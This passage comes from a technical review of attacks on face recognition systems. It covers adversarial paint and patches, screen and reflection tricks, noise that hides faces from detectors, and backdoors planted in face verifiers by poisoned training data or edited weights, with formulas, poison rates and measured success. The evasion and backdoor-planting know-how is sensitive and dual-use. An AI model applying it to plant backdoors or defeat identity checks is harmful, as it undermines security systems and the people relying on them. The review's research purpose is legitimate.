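Borsukiewicz and colleagues wanted a pattern that anyone could paint, so they optimised only the width, angle and colours of the stripes or chevrons. They did this on digital faces, then used the image generator GPT-5.2 to paint the most promising patterns onto 92 photographs. On these pictures, the best pattern reduced the average accuracy of ten recognition models to 26.2%.

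Real paint was much less effective. Three painters applied the patterns to 20 volunteers, spending 5 to 10 minutes on each face, and the team took 1,120 photographs.

| Pattern | Average accuracy, ten models | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paint | 99.5% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Optimised stripes, restricted colours | 82.8% | 62.1% | 96.8% |
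| Optimised chevrons | 80.2% | 48.7% | 97.2% |

The random pattern served as a control, which the 2016 experiment lacked. It lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while the optimised chevrons lowered it by about 19, so most of the effect came from the design rather than from having paint on the face.

The attack worked less well in reality than in simulation for at least two reasons. Real paint differs from generated paint, and the volunteers' photographs were easier to match. Each volunteer was photographed on a single day with consistent lighting, while the simulation used celebrity pictures taken on different occasions. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the paint pushed similarity scores towards the threshold, though often not past it. They expect it to work better against a search of a very large gallery, where the threshold has to be stricter.

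Several volunteers also reported that Face ID, Apple's system for unlocking iPhones, failed while they wore an optimised pattern. The study gives no count of these failures and no comparison with random paint, so the reports justify little more than a proper test.

### A phone screen near the mouth

DiPA displays its patterns on a phone instead of printing them. Leonenkova and colleagues computed each pattern on three surrogate models. Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, for 125 trials per method. The system failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 48% of trials with the basic version and 56% with a version that added a total variation penalty, which smooths the pattern. The researchers had expected the penalty to matter less on a screen, but the smoother patterns did slightly better, though by only ten trials.

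Leonenkova and colleagues note that the camera still detected people correctly when the phone held in front of the mouth showed a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, but they give no rate for this. Three earlier attacks, shown on the same phone, succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials. One of them was the pattern from Adversarial Mask, which was designed for fabric that covers much of the face, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the pattern works on such fabric.

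This test used only five people and an unnamed camera, but the camera was a complete commercial device that the attackers had not studied. The result supports the claim that surrogate attacks can transfer through a real lens about half the time. It doesn't show whether the camera was set to a strict threshold, which would make dodging easier.

### A reflection in a sheet of glass

Ghost Attack borrows a theatrical trick called Pepper's ghost. A sheet of glass stands at about 45 degrees between the camera and the attacker, and a tablet lying below it shows the victim's face. The camera records a mixture:

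captured image = (1 − R) · attacker + R · victim

R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% here. If both faces are equally bright, the victim's image contributes only 9% of the light in the picture. If the victim's image is ten times as bright as the attacker's face, the two contribute almost equally (0.90 for the victim and 0.91 for the attacker). Fitzsimmons and Czajka varied the brightness ratio by dimming the laptop screen that stood in for the attacker. A real attacker can't dim their own face in a lit room, and would need a brighter display or more reflective glass.

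The paper's headline figure is that ArcFace accepted 32.75% of the attacked frames at a false match rate of 5%. Most of those matches were to a third person who appeared in neither image, and only 6.73% of frames matched the intended victim. At that rate, a stranger would match about five people on average in a gallery of 100, so matches to third persons aren't surprising. At a false match rate of 1%, which is still 100 times NIST's limit, matches to the intended victim ranged from 0% for ArcFace and MagFace to 7.26% for the most vulnerable of the five models. The frames included both weak and strong reflections, so the attack probably did better than these averages in its best setting.

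The spoof-check results offer little evidence that the reflection deceives a working spoof check. The three models accepted between 80% and 96% of frames with strong reflections, but they also accepted 90% to 95% of frames without any attack. Those frames were photographs of a laptop screen, which a spoof check should reject, so the models were already poor at recognising screens. For two of the three models, adding the reflection lowered the acceptance rate.

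Fitzsimmons and Czajka used a screen to make the test easier to repeat, and they conclude that live subjects would not change their main findings. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* also rephotographed faces from a display, so every test contained the same physical noise. Using a screen is a reasonable way to compare conditions, but it can't establish how an attack works on a moving, three-dimensional face, which is what a spoof check has to evaluate.

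### Streets, airports and phones

Most of the research on these attacks has been done in the laboratory. Of the 40 papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 26 worked in laboratory settings, where researchers typically photograph a subject and feed the picture to an open model or an online service. Only four tested complete systems, such as the unlocking function of an iPhone 11 or a Samsung Galaxy S10, in uncontrolled conditions.

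Taking many photographs doesn't make up for testing few people. All three attackers in the 2016 study could dodge, but they were not randomly chosen, and even if only 37% of the population could dodge, three randomly chosen people would all succeed about 5% of the time.

A success rate per photograph can also mislead, because a camera usually takes more than one. Someone who walks past a street camera has to avoid a match in every frame the system checks. If a pattern works in 97% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of avoiding a match in all 30 frames is only about 40%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real chance would be higher, but still below 97%. Repetition helps an impersonator, however. Against the most vulnerable model in the Ghost Attack study, 7.26% of frames matched at a false match rate of 1%, but 27 of the 100 videos contained at least one matching frame.

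Researchers disagree about whether attacks are easier on the street. Sharif and colleagues warned that an attacker on the street may be unable to control the light or the distance to the camera, and either can stop a pattern from working. Borsukiewicz and colleagues consider their well-lit, high-quality photographs a harder test for an attack than everyday pictures, because poor images bring genuine scores closer to the threshold. Both effects are plausible, but neither study measured them outdoors.

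An airport gate is closer to laboratory conditions, with steady light, a short distance and a cooperative subject. But staff are often nearby and would easily notice chevrons on the face, a phone at the mouth or a sheet of glass. Glasses and makeup are more realistic there, but the evidence that they work comes mainly from tests where the attacker knew the model or the system had no spoof check.

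The attack's goal matters most for phones, because a thief has to impersonate the owner. Volunteers' own phones rejected them when they were painted, but this is no evidence that a stranger could get in. The 3D-printed surfaces of 2023 are better evidence because they got past two phone systems, though two are too few to show how common the weakness was.

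## How can a face be hidden from a face detector?

Attacks that use glasses, paint or a phone screen change what the feature extractor computes from a detected face. An attacker can also target the face detector, which runs earlier. If the detector finds no face, the system never computes an embedding, so it cannot match the person to anyone in the gallery.

Someone who hides from a face detector, unlike a dodger, doesn't need a stored reference to work against. Hiding successfully also blocks other software that works on faces, such as programs that guess age or emotion. But hiding is useless at a login or an airport gate, because a system that finds no face lets nobody in. It mainly suits people who don't want software to process their face, such as passers-by under a street camera or people whose photographs others collect from the web.

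### Why every box has to fail

A neural face detector scores thousands of candidate boxes of different sizes and positions, many of which cover the same face. It drops every box whose confidence is below a cut-off. It then removes duplicates through non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 10 pixels, they share 9,000 pixels and cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82.

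An attacker who leaves the detector itself untouched (a backdoored detector is a different attack) has to solve this problem:

find an x′ with pᵢ(x′) < δ for every box i where IoU(bᵢ, f) ≥ θ

Here pᵢ is the confidence for box bᵢ, δ is the confidence cut-off, f is the true box around the face, and θ is the overlap with f at which a box counts as having found the face, often 0.5. As before, the change is limited in size or in the area it covers.

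In an invented example, three boxes cover one face and the cut-off is 0.70:

| Box | Unaltered picture | Attack on the best box | Attack on all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| B, a few pixels to the right | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| C, slightly larger | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Output | A | B | No face |

In the unaltered picture, the detector keeps A and deletes B and C as duplicates. An attack on A alone removes A, but the detector still finds the face because B then has the highest score. The third attack lowers A's score much less, but it hides the face because no box scores as high as 0.70.

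### Makeup against light and dark

The best-known attempt to hide a face targeted the Viola–Jones detector, an older design that slides a window over the picture and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. For example, it checks whether the band across the eyes is darker than the cheeks. It makes these comparisons in 20 to 25 stages and rejects a window that fails any stage, so reversing a few contrasts can be enough to hide a face.

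The artist Adam Harvey's *CV Dazzle*, which began as a master's thesis in 2010, describes makeup and hairstyles designed to reverse the pattern of light and dark areas that the detector uses to find a face. The designs lighten areas that are normally dark, darken areas that are normally light, cover part of the bridge of the nose and make the two halves of the face differ. DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines* calls the ideal result an "anti-face" and warns that ordinary eyeliner has the opposite effect, because it emphasises the dark areas in that pattern.

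Harvey tested five looks on four versions of the detector in OpenCV, a free software library. Nineteen of the 20 combinations hid the face. The photographs were posed and lit like passport pictures, and Harvey cautions that light from another direction would move the shadows and change the result.

The looks soon stopped working. DIS Magazine reported that they also worked against Facebook's software, but *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (2016) found that Facebook detected the faces in the paper's example pictures of CV Dazzle. Facebook also detected faces behind the Privacy Visor, glasses that shine near-infrared light at the camera. Harvey has advised against the first five looks since 2016, because security systems had replaced Viola–Jones with neural networks. Harvey's later design, HyperFace, covered a scarf with decoys that Viola–Jones detected as faces, but it doesn't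 work on neural detectors either.

Neural detectors probably resist such makeup because they learn from so many kinds of face. WIDER FACE, a standard training set, contains 393,703 labeled faces, including many with makeup, odd lighting or partial covering, so a detector trained on it is unlikely to depend on one or two contrasts. Harvey's two newer looks, from 2020, target recognition by neural networks, and so do the painted stripes that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested. Harvey's published detection results cover only the older designs.

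Noever and McKee (2024), in *Novel AI Camera Camouflage*, looked for makeup that would attract less attention. They darkened lines across the brow, the bridge of the nose and the jaw, some of them on a portrait made with the image generator Midjourney. When they removed the lines one at a time, BetaFaceAPI, an online face analysis service, detected the face again only after they removed the vertical lines near the eyebrows. They also placed randomly generated shapes over faces and kept the patterns that stopped the Viola–Jones method from detecting the face.

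Noever and McKee give no success rates and acknowledge that they didn't test neural detectors such as MTCNN or RetinaFace. Their work shows that some subtle patterns can hide some pictures from one current service, but not that a person wearing the makeup could walk past a modern camera undetected. They also use image files with a transparent layer, so that people see a normal face while the software reads a different picture underneath. This trick can't work in front of a camera.

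### Noise and patches against neural detectors

Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, turned the condition on every box into a quantity that a computer can minimise:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + λ · Σᵢ max(0, Fᵢ(x′) − Bᵢ(x′))

Fᵢ and Bᵢ are the detector's raw scores for "face" and "background" in box i, and λ sets the importance of hiding relative to keeping the change small. A box adds to the sum only while "face" is ahead, so the attack stops spending effort on boxes that have already failed. (The published formula has the two scores in the opposite order, which would reward detection.)

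Bose and Aarabi used this formula to train a generator that takes a photograph and outputs faint noise to add to it. They attacked Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions and then classifies each one. As with AdvFaceGAN, only the training requires the model's weights. The finished generator processes 1,000 pictures in 1.21 seconds, while the Carlini–Wagner method needs more than 6,300 seconds.

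The table shows how many of 600 faces the detector found.

| Confidence cut-off | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 599 | 8 |
| 0.70 | 597 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 563 | 0 |

A stricter detection cut-off helps a person hide, just as a stricter verification threshold helps a dodger. Saving the pictures as JPEG files at quality 75 raised the share of faces found from 0.5% to 5%. These results come from the detector the generator was trained against, so they don't show that the noise would work on another detector.

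An attacker who uses faint noise also has to submit the altered picture to the detector as a file. Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, used printed patches instead. MTCNN runs three small networks in sequence. The first scans a series of shrunken copies of the picture, each 0.709 times the size of the last, through a window of 12 by 12 pixels. It passes likely regions on to the other two. A face 120 pixels wide fits the window after about seven reductions, when a 30-pixel patch on the cheek is about three pixels wide. The shrinking removes most of a pattern's detail, which is one reason MTCNN had seemed robust.

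Kaziakhmedov and colleagues attacked only the first of MTCNN's three networks, since the other two process only the regions that it passes on. They optimised their patches at three scales and over pictures with different head positions and brightness, a form of expectation over transformation. They then printed the patches in black and white and attached them to a person's cheeks or to a medical mask. In videos taken at close, medium and long range, MTCNN missed the face much more often with the patches in either place. But this was a white-box attack, and the patches didn't transfer well to people who weren't in the training pictures, so each wearer would need a new set.

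### One patch for every face

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, looked for a single patch that hides anyone's face. They pasted a square, a quarter of the face's area, onto the forehead in digital pictures and lowered the scores of all boxes whose IoU with the real face was above 0.6. The table gives results for the easiest part of WIDER FACE at a cut-off of 0.99.

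| Patch | Real faces found | Detections that were real faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 99.0% |
| Random noise | 54.9% | 99.1% |
| Photographs of other faces (three tried) | 30.2% to 39.5% | 51.8% to 98.4% |
| Optimised to hide the face | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Optimised to hide the face and the patch | 20.6% | 98.2% |

The first optimised patch hid nearly every face, but the detector usually reported the patch itself as a face. Whatever the starting picture, even a lemon or a parachute, the patches came to look like faces during optimisation. An operator would still get an alert for a face in almost the same place, but the cropped image would show the patch instead of the person.

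The detector's training may explain why this happens. In training, a box is labelled as background if its IoU with the nearest face is below 0.4. The patch has a quarter of the face's area, so the IoU between the patch and the box around the real face is 0.25. If the detector detects the patch as a small face, the larger box resembles the poorly fitting boxes that it learned to reject. The pasted photographs hid more faces than random noise did, which is consistent with this explanation. But the optimised patches worked far better than any photograph, so resemblance to a face can't be the whole reason.

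To avoid false alerts, Yang and colleagues also penalised high-scoring boxes on the patch itself. With this penalty, the detector still found about one face in five (last row of the table). The method depends heavily on patch size. With the patch shrunk to 60%, the detector found 62.5% of faces, close to the 73.4% it found without a patch.

The first kind of patch also worked to some extent against a detector it wasn't made on. Patches made on two other detectors, SSD and RetinaNet, reduced the share of faces the target found to 29.9% and 28.7%. A patch made on Faster R-CNN reduced it to 3.8%, but Faster R-CNN used the target as its first stage, so the two were hardly independent. Yang and colleagues didn't print out the patches, and the cut-off of 0.99 makes faces easier to hide.

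### Patterns around the face

A patch on the forehead is conspicuous and covers part of the face. *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* (Okano, Ito and colleagues, 2024) leaves the person untouched and changes only the background, as someone might do in a video call. This is harder because a detector that can find tiny faces bases each decision on a small area of the image, and a distant patch may lie outside it. The attack therefore scales the patch to the size of the face and repeats it across the background, so that some of it is near the face wherever the person stands. It tries to shift the detector's predicted boxes away from the face until they overlap it too little to count as a detection, instead of making the face look like background.

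They tested single-person pictures from two collections, one with mostly small faces and one with mostly large ones. These are the shares of faces that three detectors found when the patch came from the same collection:

| Detector | Small faces | Large faces |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 17% | 94% |
| S3FD | 66% | 97% |
| RetinaFace | 65% | 95% |

The method barely works on large faces, the kind a webcam usually records. The optimised pattern may also contribute little to the results for small faces. Patches made from the other collection gave almost identical numbers (MTCNN found 512 of 3,000 small faces instead of 513), and Okano and colleagues suspect that the optimisation often failed to get started. Their comparison used single patches in random places rather than random wallpaper, so a busy background alone might have had much the same effect. The reference boxes also came from S3FD, and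 MTCNN may miss some of those small faces even without a patch.

This experiment also shows that average precision, the usual score for detectors, can stay high when an attack succeeds. It was still 1.0 for MTCNN on the small faces, although MTCNN had missed 83% of them. Average precision depends on whether real faces rank above false ones. If an attack lowers the detector's confidence in every real face from 0.99 to 0.60 and the background stays at 0.10, the ranking is unchanged, but a detector with a cut-off of 0.70 misses every face.

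### Spoiling the raw material of deepfakes

People who hide faces in photographs are often trying to protect themselves. Face-swapping software, which made the original deepfakes, usually learns from thousands of pictures of the victim, and its users rely on a face detector to cut out the faces. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proposed adding noise to photographs before posting them so that the detector fails.

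Missing faces are only part of the aim, because false detections also ruin a training set. For a noise pattern z, the attack maximises:

Σ log(1 − pᵢ(x + z)) over boxes on real faces + Σ log pⱼ(x + z) over boxes elsewhere, while ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε

The first sum grows as the detector's confidence in the real faces falls, and the second grows as its confidence in faces that aren't there rises. Li and colleagues ran the detector again after each update because the noise also changes which regions some detectors propose.

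Li and colleagues scored a detector by subtracting its false detections from its true ones and dividing by the number of real faces. A detector that finds two of ten faces and reports 51 false ones scores (2 − 51)/10 = −4.9. On 909 pictures, their noise lowered the score of one version of Faster R-CNN from 0.81 to −4.89, with little visible change to the pictures. They also rebuilt Bose and Aarabi's generator, which lowered the score only to 0.17 and left visible marks on the skin.

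A noise pattern made on this version of Faster R-CNN transferred poorly to a second version with a different base network, lowering its score only from 0.82 to 0.41. The pattern worked better on a retrained copy of the same network, whose score fell from 0.84 to −2.11. Optimising the noise against four detectors together lowered the scores of three unseen ones to between −0.26 and −1.72, but made the noise more visible. The unseen detectors used base networks from the same two families as the four known ones.

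Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in a second paper called *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, built on that similarity. Detectors differ most in their final layers, which produce the boxes and scores, but most developers start from one of a few base networks that turn the picture into intermediate features. Noise fitted to one detector's final scores may exploit peculiarities of those last layers. Noise that disrupts the shared kind of features should harm any detector that relies on them. The attack, FacePoison, minimises:

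Σₖ αₖ · (Mₖ · hₖ(x′))

Here hₖ is the list of features in layer k, αₖ is the layer's weight, and Mₖ gives the importance of each feature. To find Mₖ, Zhu and colleagues measure how much each feature contributes to the similarity between the last layer's outputs for the original and altered pictures. Reducing the important features moves the altered picture's features away from the original's. The calculation doesn't use the detector's training objective, so the same method works for detectors with different designs.

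The next table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of faces found with the share of detections that are actually faces. No colour value changed by more than 8 levels.

| Detector tested | No noise | Noise made on RetinaFace | Noise made on YOLO5Face | Noise made on PyramidBox | Noise made on S3FD | Noise made on DSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | 94.0% | 0.6% | 84.2% | 76.8% | 66.9% | 70.6% |
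| YOLO5Face | 98.4% | 89.8% | 0.3% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| PyramidBox | 98.7% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 0.4% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| S3FD | 98.0% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 8.3% | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| DSFD | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 2.9% | 16.5% | 5.0% |

PyramidBox, S3FD and DSFD all use VGG16 as their base network, and noise made on one of them nearly disables the other two. RetinaFace and YOLO5Face use different, smaller networks, and noise made on them hardly affects the VGG16 group. The results fit the argument about shared features, but they show that most of the benefit depends on a shared base network. Zhu and colleagues didn't run the same transfer test with noise aimed at the final scores, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

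The noise still worked after simulated processing by Facebook and Twitter, with no F1 score above 6%. A purifier, a network trained to remove such noise, raised the scores to between 54.5% and 86.2%.

Zhu and colleagues then trained seven face-swapping models on protected pictures. They judged the output by structural similarity, where 100% means the images are identical. Similarity was 89% to 93% with random noise and 1.7% to 87% with FacePoison. It was lowest with YOLO5Face, which found no faces, so the software cut out black squares and the models learned to produce them. With the three VGG16 detectors, most values were still above 70%.

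These tests assume that the deepfake maker uses the detector that the noise targets and doesn't look at the results. A person who noticed the black squares could switch detectors or crop the faces by hand. Zhu and colleagues say that their noise doesn't easily affect older detectors without neural networks, so an outdated program might be enough to get around it. Similarity stayed at about 90% when only a fifth of the training faces were protected, so earlier unprotected photographs could undo the benefit.

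Deepfake makers also gain an advantage over time. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) argues that noise against face recognition gives "a false sense of privacy" because operators keep retraining their systems, and the same objection applies to noise against face detectors. The detectors in the 2024 experiments were already several years old, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones.

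### Hidden faces and visible people

A detector that looks for whole bodies can still find a person whose face is hidden. It can count people and follow them across the picture, and its operator can use their clothes or route to trace them to a place where another camera captures their face.

Two recent studies of pedestrians address a different problem, hiding a person from a person detector. *VFACamou* (2026) designs patterned clothing and reports success rates of 40% to 96% against eight person detectors. It also reports that printed textures worked outdoors from several angles and distances. These rates can't be compared with those for faces, because clothing has much more room for a pattern than a forehead, and a face detector may still find the wearer's face.

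In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) found that a person detector's confidence depends on distance, angle, camera height and light. They used no special clothing, but calculated routes through the areas where confidence was lowest. For Faster R-CNN, the best routes lowered the highest confidence along the way by 0.09 on average. If a direct route peaked at 0.95, that drop would leave 0.86, which is still above most cut-offs, so the technique would seldom prevent detection.

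Hiding a face from people is harder than hiding it from a face detector. *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* cites an experiment in which people found 60% of faces when only a quarter of each face was visible. Google's photo software Picasa needed 60% of the face to be visible for similar accuracy. The paper also notes that distinctive faces are easier to remember, so bold makeup may help a witness or a guard recognise the wearer later. Noever and McKee make an exception for cameras that nobody watches, such as a street camera at night that records only when it detects a face.

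Hiding a face from the detector prevents an automatic search for the person's name, which matters when software checks thousands of passers-by, too many for people to check. But the recording may still exist, and an investigator who finds it can crop the face by hand and submit it to the search. An operator who runs both face and body detectors could flag anyone with a detected body but no detected face, though this would also flag people who look down or turn away.

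## How is a backdoor planted in a face verification model?

A backdoor attacker alters the model beforehand to add a hidden rule, such as "anyone wearing these sunglasses is Anna", whereas people who hide from a detector or avoid a match have to work against the model as its developers made it.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding altered photographs to the collection a developer will train on. An attacker who supplies the finished model can also change the training procedure or edit the weights. This supplier might be a company hired to train the model or a stranger who posts it on a public website. Poisoning the data and supplying the model are both supply-chain attacks, in which the victim receives the backdoor along with data or software from somebody else.

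### Blending a trigger into a photograph

To poison a photograph, the attacker adds the trigger to it. The formula that Le Roux and colleagues use can be written as:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · (α · T + (1 − α) · x)

As with printed patterns, M is 1 where the trigger covers the photograph and 0 elsewhere. T is the trigger and α is its opacity. If α is 0.2, a pixel value of 100 under a trigger value of 200 becomes 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120, a change that may be hard to notice. If α is 1, the trigger completely hides whatever is under it, as real sunglasses would. A trigger can also be a faint wave pattern over the whole face, with M equal to 1 everywhere.

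The poison rate β is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. With m poisoned images and n clean ones:

β = m / (n + m)

In poison-label attacks, the attacker also changes the labels on the photographs. For example, they might put sunglasses on pictures of many people and label them all "Anna", so that the network learns to associate the sunglasses with her. Anyone who checks the labels can see they are wrong. In clean-label attacks, the attacker adds the trigger only to real pictures of Anna, so every label stays correct. The network is then less likely to rely on the trigger, because it can recognise Anna from her face.

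The size of the trigger affects how much the choice between poison-label and clean-label training matters. In one of Le Roux and colleagues' systems, a small patch made the extractor match different people in 97.8% of pairs after poison-label training, but in only 4.1% after clean-label training. A wave pattern over the whole face succeeded more than 90% of the time with either method.

Backdoors also differ in who can use them and whom they match:

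| Backdoor | Who can use it | Whom they match |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One chosen attacker | One chosen victim |
| All-to-one | Anyone with the trigger | One target identity |
| Master-key | Someone with the chosen face or trigger | Everyone enrolled |

### Sunglasses, tattoos and smiles

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an insider who can add a few photographs to the training data but knows nothing about the model or the rest of the data. They trained a classifier on frames from a collection of about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They added 57 frames of other people with purple sunglasses, all labelled with the target's name, for a poison rate of roughly 0.01%. The attack then succeeded about 90% of the time. Accuracy on unaltered faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for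 a clean model, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

An attacker needs even fewer examples if only one particular photograph has to work as the key. The attack succeeded in all ten trials with five slightly noisy copies of that photograph, labelled with the victim's name.

The trigger can also be fainter in training than in the attack. Chen and colleagues blended sunglasses into the training images at 20% opacity and used solid ones in the attack. With 57 poisoned training images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with purple sunglasses, but only 7.25% of the time with large black-framed glasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they change a larger area around the eyes.

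These results come from glasses that software pasted onto the pictures, and real glasses were less reliable. Five friends of the researchers wore real glasses and posed at five angles each. The researchers poisoned the model with the photographs of four friends, plus some edited images, and tested it on the fifth. With sunglasses, the attack worked at every angle for two of the five people after 40 poisoned examples, but it still failed at some angles for the others after 200. With reading glasses and 80 examples, it worked at at least one angle for each person. Five photographs per person are too few for a precise success rate, but the test showed that a backdoor can work for someone who wasn't in the poisoned data.

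In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven objects as backdoor triggers. They took 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers with and without dot stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings, then retrained the last layers of three networks to name the volunteers, using data in which 25% of the images were poisoned. Depending on the network, the attack succeeded 58% to 85% of the time with earrings and 81% to 100% of the time with the other six objects. On one network, the earring attack also lowered accuracy on ordinary faces to 63%.

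Earrings worked poorly as triggers because people wear them outside the face area. When the researchers edited the pictures to move the earrings onto the face, the success rate rose from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face reduced their success rate from 99% to 81%. The networks relied mainly on the middle of the face, so they learned triggers there more easily.

The 25% poison rate amounted to only about 140 photographs because the training set was so small. A more serious limitation than the poison rate is that the test photographs showed the same ten volunteers who had worn the triggers in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that a stranger could use the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues also tried four existing defences, none of which detected more than 60% of the poisoned models or images for any of the six effective objects.

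Other triggers are part of the face itself. *FaceHack* (2020) uses facial characteristics, such as a smile, that can be customised for each person. These triggers are large and vary between faces, whereas the defences of the time mostly looked for small, fixed patterns.

### Why a deployed verifier is a different target

Chen et al. and Wenger et al. both attacked closed-set classifiers. A developer who turns such a classifier into a verifier discards its final layer and the list of names that goes with it.

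Using a network for verification without its final layer can remove a backdoor entirely. In one test, Chen and colleagues took a network that had learned from clean data and trained only its final layer on poisoned data. With 230 poisoned frames, the attack using purple sunglasses succeeded 93% of the time. But the whole backdoor was in the final layer, so discarding that layer would have removed it.

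A backdoor survives only if it also changes the embeddings. The trigger then has to move any face towards one region of the embedding space, and the attacker needs a stored reference in that region. The reference could belong to the target person from the training data, if that person happens to be enrolled. Otherwise an accomplice can enrol while wearing the trigger, and anyone who later wears it can match the accomplice. (*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a related attack that plants the trigger only at enrolment and leaves the training data alone.)

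Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, tested whether closed-set attacks also work when a network verifies people who weren't in its training data. They trained poisoned classifiers on between 5 and 100 people, then used the networks to verify other people. The table shows their results on LFW for networks trained on 100 people, at a false match rate of one in 1,000. "Genuine pairs rejected" refers to ordinary faces, and "trigger failed" is the share of comparisons in which a face with the trigger didn't match the target.

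| Model | Sunglasses: genuine pairs rejected | Sunglasses: trigger failed | Hat: genuine pairs rejected | Hat: trigger failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 57.5% | 81.1% | 44.6% | 71.6% |
| ArcFace | 59.1% | 29.5% | 41.0% | 26.4% |
| MagFace | 77.3% | 93.1% | 53.8% | 86.3% |
| QMagFace | 75.6% | 92.7% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

No operator would deploy a verifier that rejects 41% or more of genuine pairs. The triggers also failed most of the time, except on ArcFace.

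Voth and colleagues conclude that closed-set attacks perform poorly in open-set recognition. But the poor results on ordinary faces suggest that 100 people are too few to teach a network to tell strangers apart, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the small training set.

Voth and colleagues' solution was a new loss function called Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. Dane (2023), a bachelor's thesis on the same method, explains that one part of the loss preserves normal behaviour without a trigger and the other produces the malicious behaviour with one. The thesis calls the attack highly effective on open-set systems. But the attacker has to control the training procedure as well as the data.

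Le Roux and colleagues later showed that poisoned data alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. They tested five extractor architectures, trained with the SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace methods on a much larger collection. After poison-label training, the models matched two different people with the same trigger in close to 100% of cases, while accuracy on ordinary faces barely changed. This suggests that the small training sets caused much of the earlier failure, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

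The attack fails when too few training images are poisoned. With a small patch as the trigger, it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on seven test sets when 0.05% of the training images were poisoned, but at most 4.2% of the time when 0.01% were. The network learned from batches of 1,024 images, so a poisoned image appeared in about every second batch at the higher rate and every tenth batch at the lower one. Le Roux and colleagues think that, at the lower rate, the network forgets the trigger between appearances.

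In a thesis on backdoors in face recognition, Unnervik (2024) observes that research on detecting backdoors has also paid little attention to open-set systems. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) addresses the detection of one-to-one backdoors in these systems.

### One face that matches everyone

Unlike an all-to-one backdoor, a master-key backdoor doesn't need a suitable reference in the system. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) made the attacker's own face the trigger. The attacker can then impersonate anyone, including people who enrol after the attack.

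Guo and colleagues trained a verifier on more than 20 million pairs of photographs, each labelled "same person" or "different people". In a small share of the pairs, they replaced one photograph with a picture of the attacker and set the label to "same person". Each of the three researchers played the attacker, with ten photographs for training and three new ones for testing. They paired each test photograph with one picture of every person in LFW, none of whom was in the training data.

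| Poison rate | Success with one photograph | Success with three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.6% to 1.8% | 1.5% to 2.7% |
| 1% | 56.1% to 79.3% | 83.8% to 86.2% |
| 2% | 81.8% to 97.3% | 94.7% to 98.7% |
| 3% | 85.1% to 98.2% | 98.9% to 99.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs was 94.5% without the backdoor and between 93.1% and 94.4% with it. Poisoning even 1% of the training pairs means altering about 200,000 of them, but this is hardly an obstacle because Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker runs the whole training process.

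The design of this verifier probably made the attack much easier. The verifier passes the differences between the two embeddings to two further layers, which are trained to output "yes" or "no". The attack trains only those two layers and leaves the extractor unchanged, so the backdoor is in the comparison step. A verifier that compares embeddings by cosine similarity has no such layers to corrupt.

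In a system like that, the attacker's embedding would have to be close to everyone else's, which is the same geometric problem that limits master faces. Le Roux and colleagues tried to create such a backdoor in ordinary extractors. In one version, they added a term to the training loss that rewards small distances between triggered faces and many other people's faces. No master-face backdoor succeeded more than 15.2% of the time, and the highest rates came from the models that performed worst at their normal task. The high success rates of 2021 are therefore weak evidence about verifiers that use cosine similarity.

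### Editing the weights without any training

An attacker who has a trained model may be able to plant a backdoor without training it further. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) describes how to plant backdoors in FaceNet by multiplying the weights of its last layer by a single matrix. The method needs only some photographs of the people it targets. The backdoor doesn't need a trigger such as a pair of glasses, so it would still work at a border where an officer asks travellers to remove theirs.

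One version makes a person impossible to match, even with their own photograph. If W is the matrix of weights in the last layer and v is an arrow of length 1 pointing to the centre of the person's embeddings, the new weights are:

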